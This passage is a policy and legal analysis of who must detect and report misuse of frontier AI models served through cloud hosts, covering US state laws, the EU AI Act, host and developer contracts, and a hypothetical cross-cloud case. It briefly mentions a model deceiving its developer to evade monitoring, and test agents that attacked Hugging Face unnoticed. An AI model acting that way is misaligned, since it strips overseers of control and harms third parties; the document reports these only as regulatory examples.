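- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

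A customer's misuse would usually have to fit the second category, which has a high threshold. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

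None of the thefts described earlier comes close to qualifying. A stolen access key lets the thief use a model but gives no access to its weights, and the largest bills were around $1 million. Read literally, the law could also exclude a much worse attack. If a hacker directed Claude step by step and caused $2 billion in damage, the cyberattack category might not apply because the hacker would have been supervising the model.

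A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

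Hosts can report voluntarily. California's portal accepts reports from the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If Amazon's reviewers found signs of a biological attack in Claude prompts, Amazon could use the portal without waiting for Anthropic. But the law sets no deadline for Amazon and does not protect it if a customer complains that it revealed confidential content.

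### New York's RAISE Act

According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers.

The March amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A host that only serves another company's model is therefore presumably not covered by the New York law either. The main difference is how quickly developers must disclose an incident. They have 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor's office has described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

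Developers send their reports to a new office within the New York Department of Financial Services, which also has broad power to write rules under the Act. The state's attorney general can sue developers. According to IRMI, the Act creates no private right of action, so the victim of an attack cannot sue a developer under it for failing to report.

The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered more of the misuse through clouds. Its list of safety incidents included unauthorised use of a frontier model that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A thief who used a stolen Bedrock key to seek help with a biological weapon might have triggered a report before anyone was hurt. The final law instead uses California's term, "critical safety incident". But even the earlier version required the developer to report, so Anthropic would still have needed Amazon or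 the victim to tell it about the theft.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

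Under EU law, a single death can be a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly caused it. So can serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A poisoning planned with a model's help might count in the EU, while in California more than 50 people would have to die or be seriously injured.

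These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act places the duty on the model's "provider", which here means the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission gave the example of a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository and remains the provider. The same reasoning should apply to Bedrock, though running a model for customers involves more than storing a copy for download.

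A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A host that adapts a model to its own chips or adds a content filter would use far less.

Hosts can have other duties under the Act when they build products. For example, when Amazon puts Claude inside its programming tool Kiro, Amazon is the provider of the AI system, but Anthropic remains the provider of the model and has the Article 55 duty.

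### Deadlines in the EU code of practice

"Without undue delay" is vague, and a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 makes it more specific. Developers can sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
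| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days after the resolution.

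Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all signed the code. The hosts' signatures cover only the models they develop themselves, so Microsoft has not promised the Commission that it will report incidents involving OpenAI's GPT models on Azure.

The code goes further than California's law in addressing incidents that a developer cannot see. It suggests that developers check outside sources, such as police reports, news coverage and social media. It also suggests ways to monitor models after release, including privacy-preserving logging. And it asks developers to make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report incidents. Anthropic could do this by giving Amazon a dedicated channel for reports about Claude, but the code would not oblige Amazon to use it.

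### Reporting an incident the developer cannot see

A developer can file a report without reading any customer's content. California requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Anthropic could write all of that from a summary by Amazon.

Getting the summary is the difficulty. Suppose that on 1 March 2027, a Bedrock customer tells an agent built on Claude Fable to attack a French power company and leaves the agent unsupervised. The attack destroys equipment worth more than $1 billion and cuts power to a region for weeks. Amazon's reviewers find the prompts on 10 March, and Amazon tells Anthropic on 20 March.

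If Anthropic recognises the incident that day, it has until 22 March to report to the AI Office under the code. New York's deadline would be 23 March and California's 4 April. Amazon would normally have deleted the original prompts by 31 March, so investigators who waited for the Californian report could find them gone.

Amazon's ten-day delay breaks none of these three laws. If Amazon never told Anthropic and Anthropic didn't find out some other way, no deadline would start. The victims could try to tell Anthropic, but a power company that can see the damage to its own systems usually can't see which model the attacker used.

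Developers sometimes depend on outsiders to detect problems even when they run the model themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint cites the delay as evidence of poor monitoring. A developer whose model ran on Bedrock could respond that it had no access to the traffic.

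SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. A developer that promised to monitor its models on every platform, but let a host withhold all traffic data, could be breaking its own framework. A cautious developer could avoid this by promising less. In Europe, the separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks gives developers another reason to ask hosts for information. Neither law specifies how much information a developer must demand before it lets a host sell its model.

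### Whether the EU's threat-to-life duty covers model hosts

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, if it applies, would put a duty directly on the host. When a hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or courts of the member state concerned. If it doesn't know which state that is, it can inform Europol or the authorities where it has its European base.

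The Act defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Its introductory text gives cloud computing as an example, so Amazon's ordinary file storage is clearly covered. A service that runs a model is harder to classify. In Bedrock's `none` mode, Amazon processes a prompt and stores nothing, which does not look like hosting.

Under `aws_review`, Amazon stores prompts mainly for its own checks. It could argue that the customer never requested this storage and only accepted it as a condition of using the model. Google would find that argument harder to make because its safety addendum is written as the customer's instruction to store the content. Outputs raise a further problem because the model, not the customer, provides them, though a plan to hurt someone would often appear in the prompt.

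No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether Article 18 covers model hosts. The argument that it does is strongest when a host stores conversations as a feature the customer asked for, and weakest under zero data retention.

If Article 18 applies, Google would have to report a prompt about poisoning a named colleague once one of its reviewers had read it, but not a prompt for a fake invoice. As under the American law on child abuse material, a host must report only what it becomes aware of, and the Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. Google would report to the authorities rather than the developer, so Anthropic might still not hear about the prompt.

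The United States has no equivalent general duty. The Stored Communications Act allows but does not require a provider to give content to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes disclosure necessary.

### Laws on security breaches

Laws on data breaches and cyberattacks set short reporting deadlines, but they usually concern harm to a service or its data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a data processor must tell its customer about a personal data breach without undue delay, and the customer generally has 72 hours to inform a regulator. Amazon might have to warn a bank if a thief with a stolen key read the bank's saved conversations, but there might be no breach of personal data if the thief only ran Claude at the bank's expense.

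Another EU law, NIS2, requires cloud companies to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident affecting their services. A customer who uses a model to write malicious software does not disrupt the host's service, so this duty would probably not apply.

### The proposed rule on foreign cloud customers

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers before giving them an account, much as banks do.

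The companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and network addresses. They would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and to certify their procedures to the department each year. A company with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have sought an exemption from the identity checks.

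A second part, on AI, would have required a cloud company to report a transaction within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer was training, or could be training, a large model capable of helping with malicious hacking. The duty applied only to training new models, so a foreign customer who used Claude to plan a hack would not have triggered it.

The identity checks applied to infrastructure on which customers can run software of their choice. Bedrock alone might not fit that description, because customers send prompts to a model that Amazon has installed. But the same Amazon account can also rent computers, so a check on the account would often have identified Bedrock customers too.

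Verified names and payment details would have made it easier to connect accounts on different clouds. They would have helped less when keys were stolen, because the verified customer would be the victim. The rule would also have affected Americans, since a host can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone to some extent.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but has not issued a final rule, so the proposal puts no duty on Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, but the AI reports came from a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked on returning to office in January 2025.

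### The case for using clouds as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments could regulate advanced AI through cloud companies, because developers need huge amounts of computing power and only a few companies can supply it. Governments often regulate other activities through intermediaries, such as banks that check their customers for signs of money laundering.

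The paper proposes four roles for cloud companies. They would protect models and infrastructure from theft as securers, keep information that regulators could ask for as record keepers, check what customers said about their own activities as verifiers, and restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules as enforcers.

Much of this would not require reading customers' content. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate whether the customer is training a very large model. The paper is mainly about such training, where the amount of computing is itself evidence.

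The argument is harder to apply to misuse of a finished model. A request for a dangerous virus uses about as much computing power as a request for a long recipe, so a host can learn little about the harm from usage records. It would have to examine prompts, which is much more intrusive. But Amazon and Google already run Claude and store some of its content for safety checks, so a duty to report what they find would not give them any new access.

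Privacy is the main objection to going further. A law firm might accept Amazon's software scanning its prompts but object if Amazon had to send suspicious ones to the government. Wrongly flagged customers could be investigated without knowing why. A law that required American hosts to search for suspicious prompts would also raise the Fourth Amendment problem again, and such a requirement in Europe could conflict with the ban on general monitoring duties.

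Such a rule might also fail to stop determined attackers, who could split requests between hosts, move to a cloud in another country, or download an open model and run it privately. Some of these routes cost money or give worse results, so the rule could still stop less capable attackers. Attackers with access to strong downloadable models would have the least reason to stay on a monitored cloud.

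A legal duty to report can produce a large number of reports, as it has in banking. American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after detecting it, and the law protects them from customer lawsuits over the report. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a penalty if it misses a real criminal but faces little consequence for an unnecessary report, so it has good reason to report doubtful cases. A host under a similar law might send the government every customer whose flags passed some threshold.

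A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Lawmakers could require a host whose own staff have confirmed serious misuse to tell the model's developer how the safeguards failed, without naming the customer. This would not help with misuse the host never noticed, and a host might review less so that it confirms less. But no law now requires Amazon to tell Anthropic when it finds a new way around Claude's safeguards, and this duty would cover that case.

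### The White House accord

Google is the only one of the three hosts covered by the main federal agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the lunch where company leaders agreed to it, but that neither company signed. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed, as did Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX.

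Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord commits companies to strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding". It set no penalties and originally had no timetable.

In December, the same six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the same six at the meeting with the administration's AI task force, so Amazon and Microsoft had apparently not joined by then.

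If an audit of Google covers its cloud business as well as its own models, the auditor could ask how Google handles suspicious Claude prompts. Anthropic's auditor could examine Anthropic's safeguards for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but would need Amazon's cooperation to see how Amazon reviews the traffic. None of the published steps requires a company to report a customer or warn another company.

According to the accord, its steps may later become law. In September, Senate negotiators were already discussing a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed it without its own reporting rules, developers could be released from their California and New York duties without taking on equivalent federal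 ones. In December, after the midterm elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue and considered a federal standard only a possibility (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

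## The contracts compared: permission to monitor, power to suspend, duty to act

Except for a few serious harms, the law lets hosts decide what to do about misuse, so any wider duty to act would have to come from a contract. Some clauses in the companies' public contracts give them permission to monitor customers by storing or reading their content, and others give them the power to suspend customers. A duty to act would require a company to investigate a suspicion, warn somebody or stop the misuse.

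The verb in a clause usually shows whether a company has to act. A company that "may" suspend an attacker can also do nothing, while "will" and "must" create an obligation.

| | Permission to monitor | Power to suspend | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "may review" content after detecting a potential violation | "may suspend" a customer or an end user | "will notify" a customer about prohibited content |
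| Google | May store and review all Advanced AI content for up to 30 days | Can suspend a customer who ignores its questions | None in the safety addendum |
| Microsoft | May sample and review content from the models it sells | May suspend or end access | Emails the customer after confirming enough abuse |
| Anthropic | "may retain and perform safety reviews on" Covered Model content | "may suspend" a customer | Will use "reasonable efforts" to tell a suspended customer |
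| OpenAI | Software may search content, and staff may read flagged content under Safety Retention | Can suspend an account | Gives written notice before withdrawing zero data retention |

The entries for Microsoft and OpenAI, and the entry for Google's power to suspend, come from documentation and announcements. The others come from contracts. Every duty listed in the last column is a duty to tell the customer, who may be the one suspected of misuse.

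### Monitoring as an exception to a privacy promise

Under clause 1.4 of its main contract, the AWS Customer Agreement (last updated 1 June 2026), Amazon will not access or use a customer's content except to provide its services or obey the law. It also will not disclose the content to "any government or third party" unless the law requires it. The permission to monitor is in the Service Terms, which take priority over this agreement. A customer could therefore argue that Amazon may do only what that permission describes.

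The permission varies with the model's developer. Bedrock also offers OpenAI's models. In October, AWS described how it monitors both developers' models in its documentation for the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate version of its cloud. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags and checks it automatically. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. If an attacker sent 200 variants of a forbidden prompt and a classifier flagged five, Amazon would have only those five to examine if the attacker used one of these OpenAI models, but all 200 if the attacker used Fable.

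Amazon can change its Customer Agreement by posting a new version, which normally takes effect at once. Anthropic's changes normally take effect after 30 days.

### How easily a company can suspend a customer

Under clause 4.1 of its Customer Agreement, Amazon may suspend a customer immediately upon notice, without proof of a crime, if it "reasonably" determines that the customer's activity could be fraudulent or poses a security risk to anyone. It may also suspend a customer for a material breach of the agreement. Amazon can suspend a single end user instead, although it would usually need the customer's help to identify that user.

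Amazon may end the agreement immediately if the customer can't fix the problem, or hasn't fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. Investigators could then lose evidence. Amazon normally promises not to delete a former customer's files for 30 days, but that promise doesn't apply when it ends the agreement this way. If the customer kept its own misuse logs in Amazon's storage, this clause wouldn't require Amazon to preserve them.

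Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set a similarly low threshold, allowing Anthropic to suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the usage policy. Anthropic only has to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, so it can apparently cut off access before the customer hears about it. Ending the contract for a breach takes 30 days' notice, and the customer can prevent it by fixing the breach, so suspension is the practical way to stop an attack in progress.

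Both Amazon and Anthropic may suspend a Bedrock customer. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of its models there, and customers accept a version of its commercial terms dated 18 August 2025. But Anthropic can't see the customer's requests and doesn't control the account, so it would need Amazon to tell it about the misuse and carry out the suspension.

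Some developers have less than this. Amazon itself sells the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the only extra terms it lists for them are the models' public licences.

### What customers must do

Amazon's contract requires customers to suspend users who misuse the service, but only permits Amazon to do so. If the travel agency from the earlier example learns that a visitor is using its chat assistant to write malicious software, it "will immediately suspend" that visitor's access under clause 2.5 of the Customer Agreement. If Amazon learns the same thing, it "may" suspend the visitor or the agency.

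Under Anthropic's terms, customers also "must cooperate" with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Amazon's Service Terms contain a similar duty.

Under Anthropic's terms, a customer who believes somebody has broken into its account "will promptly notify" Anthropic. The terms for Bedrock customers contain the same sentence, so a company that discovers someone using its stolen Amazon key to run Claude should tell Anthropic as well as Amazon. This is the clearest duty in these contracts to tell a developer about misuse on a host's service. Many victims probably don't know they have this duty, because they log in through Amazon and pay Amazon's bill. The duty also doesn't help if the customer never notices the theft.

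Claude customers on Bedrock must follow both AWS's policies and Anthropic's usage policy. AWS's Responsible AI Policy covers other companies' models as well as its own, and forbids uses such as intentional deception, harassment and the abuse of children. Anthropic's terms also require customers to obey the cloud company's policies. But these contracts don't oblige either company to enforce the other's rules.

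### What the companies must do

Amazon's clearest duty is in clause 1.4 of the Service Terms that AWS published on 11 May 2026. AWS has since revised other parts of those terms. If Amazon reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or the agreement, it "will notify" the customer and may ask the customer to remove it. If the customer does nothing for two business days, Amazon may remove the content or suspend the service. It may also remove illegal content without warning.

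The clause seems designed for a website or file that stays on Amazon's computers. Amazon's terms treat a model's answers as the customer's content, so the clause could also cover an answer containing malicious code. But removing Amazon's copy would achieve little once the customer had read the answer, and notifying the customer would warn an attacker that someone had noticed the misuse.

Anthropic made a broader promise in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). When it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it "will quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class. These are public commitments to the US government, not clauses in a customer contract, so a customer or victim would probably struggle to enforce them. On Bedrock, Anthropic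 would also depend on Amazon to identify patterns of misuse.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could help a reviewer at Amazon decide which techniques to report urgently, but not whether to report a customer, because it scores only techniques.

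### Duties of confidentiality

The contracts contain firmer duties to keep information private than to share it. Suppose an Amazon reviewer reads a Bedrock customer's plan to poison a water supply. The privacy promise in the Customer Agreement lets Amazon give the prompt to the police if necessary to comply with the law, and the Service Terms add an exception for child sexual abuse material. Neither clause clearly lets Amazon hand over other prompts, including this one, when the law doesn't require it.

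Amazon would probably warn the police anyway, and it would risk little. The Customer Agreement limits most damages to what the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months. Amazon could also report its concern without quoting the prompt. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle in ordinary cases, where a reviewer suspects fraud but can't point to an emergency.

Anthropic treats customers' prompts and answers as confidential. It may share them with its own employees, agents and advisers who need to know, and with others if the law requires it. If Anthropic finds a fraudster in Foundry, it would therefore struggle to justify voluntarily sending the prompts to Microsoft. The contract is less clear about whether Anthropic may share its own conclusion that the account looks fraudulent, since the customer didn't write that.

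### What the disclaimers cover

Anthropic tells customers in its Service Specific Terms that it is "not responsible for Marketplace Platforms", meaning other companies' cloud services and marketplaces, such as Bedrock, through which it offers Claude. This version of the terms is undated, but it still uses the name Vertex AI and already includes the Covered Model rules.

The disclaimer covers the cloud company's platform and other services, but not Claude itself. If Amazon suspends a customer by mistake, the customer can't expect compensation from Anthropic. The disclaimer probably also applies if Amazon's reviewers fail to notice a thief using the customer's key. Only the customer has agreed to it, so it doesn't bind the victim of an attack or settle what Amazon and Anthropic owe each other.

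In the same document, Anthropic also claims the right to retain and review Covered Model content from those platforms. The two positions are compatible, because a right to review content isn't a duty to review it. But a developer that reserves this right has a weaker case for saying that misuse on those platforms isn't its concern.

Amazon and Anthropic also pass the cost of lawsuits on to customers. If someone harmed by a Bedrock customer sued Amazon, the customer would have to defend Amazon and cover its losses. Anthropic's customers have a similar obligation when a claim concerns use that breaks Anthropic's rules. These promises are worth little if the customer is a criminal with no traceable money.

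Amazon makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless Amazon's own breach caused it. Read literally, this term could require a company whose key was stolen to cover Amazon's losses from an attack that the thief carried out with Bedrock. A court might not accept that result, but the wording gives customers another reason to protect their keys.

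### Why companies might prefer "may"

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at the University of Cambridge described some of the reasons for this caution before ChatGPT existed, in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020). They examined cloud services for tasks such as recognising faces and translating text. They proposed that a provider record details of each request, search the records for signs of misuse and have suspicious cases reviewed.

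Facial recognition was their main example. A customer that submits faces at a very high rate, or pictures of large crowds, might be running mass surveillance. Repeated searches for one face might mean that the customer is tracking that person. A provider could also compare a customer's activity with the same customer's past activity and with other customers' activity. The researchers didn't test these signs on real traffic, so their work doesn't show how often a provider would be right to suspect misuse.

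A provider can detect several of the signs from the usage counts it already collects for billing. But counts show little about what a customer is asking a general-purpose model like Claude, so the provider has to examine the content.

Javadi and colleagues argued that under European data protection law, a provider that decides why and how to monitor is probably a data controller, the party with the main legal responsibility. For health records and other sensitive data, the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned, but it can't identify them without first processing the data.

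The 2026 contracts seem designed to avoid this problem. Google's addendum describes Google's monitoring as done on the customer's instruction. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded similar wording in Amazon's June terms, in which customers "agree and instruct" that Amazon may review their content. A company acting on a customer's instruction can present itself as a data processor, which has fewer duties. A regulator might not accept this, because the companies chose the purpose of the monitoring and customers can't use the models without agreeing to it.

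The researchers also suggested that a provider might prefer to "play dumb". Under the EU rules of the time, a hosting company was generally protected from liability for illegal material it didn't know about, but had to remove the material promptly once it knew, so monitoring could create obligations. The Digital Services Act has since weakened this argument, because a provider doesn't lose its protection merely by searching for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. But what it finds can still create a duty to act, so Amazon has a reason to reserve the right to monitor without promising to do so.

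*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a later conference poster by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, sets out the choices in designing a monitoring system. A provider can examine only metadata or the content too, study each customer separately or compare customers, and keep its records temporarily or permanently. For Claude Fable on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the hosts have chosen to keep content temporarily. They have said much less about comparing customers.

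In the 2020 proposal, a single provider offers the model, monitors its use and deals with the customer. The proposal therefore doesn't address what happens when Amazon runs a model that Anthropic built, or which of them should tell the other about a suspicious account.

### The unpublished agreements between hosts and developers

The agreements between hosts and developers might contain the duties that are missing from the customer contracts. For instance, Amazon may have promised Anthropic that it would review flagged prompts within a day or report every new jailbreak. These agreements are largely unpublished, so customers and victims can't check whether they contain such duties.

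Some of what the companies have agreed is public. Amazon tells customers that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention and human review for the Fable models. AWS said in its September launch post that Covered Models are subject to extra retention, safety review and access policies "wherever they're offered", so Anthropic has presumably set similar conditions for Google and Microsoft.

Amazon may also terminate its Customer Agreement immediately if a technology partner ends its relationship with Amazon or requires Amazon to change how it provides the partner's technology. This shows that Amazon has prepared for a supplier that can demand such a change, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic can.

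These traces cover access to models and the general rules for using them. They don't show how quickly Amazon must review a flag or whether it must give Anthropic the name of a customer it suspends.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off access to two models, rather than one customer's access. It was acting on an order from the US Commerce Department, as an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

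The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic could revoke access to Claude Fable 5 directly on its own services, but on Bedrock it needed Amazon to do so. At 9:26 pm Eastern time, Amazon posted a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status updates. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same statement. Other Claude models kept working.

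The notice appeared four hours and five minutes after the order reached Anthropic. That is only a rough measure of speed, because the notice doesn't give the time when Amazon stopped the last request.

The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable access through the clouds as quickly as possible. In the meantime, Microsoft had made Claude in Foundry generally available without the two suspended models, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*.

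Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 3:50 pm Japanese time on 1 July (2:50 am Eastern), but the model was not yet fully back. Requests through Bedrock's newer entry point failed in all five regions Classmethod tried, and the global routing option also returned errors.

### Why the withdrawal shows little about stopping one customer

The withdrawal shows that Amazon can act within hours on a request from Anthropic backed by a government order. Anthropic knew the names of the two models, and nobody had to read prompts, consider an innocent explanation or choose between accounts. Stopping a suspicious customer may require those judgments, and Anthropic normally wouldn't know which Bedrock account was sending dangerous requests. A classifier's flag also has neither the legal force nor the publicity of a government order.

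The government had wanted to exclude only some users, but Anthropic responded by shutting out all of them. This doesn't show that hosts can't act selectively, because nationality is much harder to check than an account number. In 2024, Amazon had blocked Bedrock for Permiso's account alone, but it found that misuse itself and didn't need a request from Anthropic.

### One organisation on three clouds

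Suppose a small biotechnology company, Larkfield, buys Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. Over two weeks, it sends 60 requests through each cloud about how a particular animal virus spreads. Any one of these requests could come from a vaccine researcher, but all 180 together suggest an attempt to make the virus more dangerous. Larkfield has no exemption from retention, and on Google Cloud it uses the version of Claude that Google runs.

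| | Bedrock | Google Cloud | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
| Who is alerted | Amazon | Google, and probably Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who reviews it | Amazon's staff may | Google's staff may, and Anthropic's terms allow it to | Anthropic's staff may |
| Who may suspend Larkfield | Amazon, or Anthropic with Amazon's help | Google, and apparently Anthropic with Google's help | Anthropic, while Microsoft controls the Azure account |
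| Who must tell another party | Neither company must tell the other | Neither company must tell the other | Neither company must tell the other |

The last row describes the published customer terms. A law or an unpublished agreement could add a duty, but the main laws on AI incidents probably don't apply before anyone is hurt.

When Amazon launched Fable 5, AWS said that retention would help Anthropic find misuse "not visible from a single exchange". Larkfield's misuse may not be visible from a single cloud either. Suppose Amazon's classifier flags four of the 60 requests on Bedrock and a reviewer emails Larkfield, which replies that it is developing a vaccine. The reviewer has seen only a third of Larkfield's requests and may reasonably believe the explanation.

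If the reviewer doesn't believe it, Amazon may suspend Larkfield. Amazon may also give Anthropic information about Larkfield's usage, but not its prompts. Amazon doesn't have to tell Anthropic anything, and Larkfield can continue through Google Cloud and Foundry.

Anthropic is best placed to see the pattern, because it receives the Foundry requests and its software probably analyses Google's logs. If it connects the two accounts, it can suspend Larkfield in Foundry on its own. It can also ask Larkfield about its use of Claude on Bedrock, since Bedrock customers have agreed to answer such questions. An honest company would probably explain its work, but a dishonest one could leave out the worst requests. If Larkfield refused to answer, Anthropic could treat that as a reason to suspend it.

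Anthropic could then ask Amazon to suspend Larkfield on Bedrock. Anthropic would struggle to justify sending the Foundry prompts as evidence, because they are Larkfield's confidential information. Amazon would have to rely on Anthropic's judgement or look again at its own 60 requests, which it normally deletes within 30 days. If Larkfield were eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Amazon might have none to review, because its October documentation gives eligible customers zero data retention until 31 December 2026.

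Anthropic has publicly promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns but has made no similar promise to the hosts. The government could therefore hear about Larkfield before Amazon or Google does.
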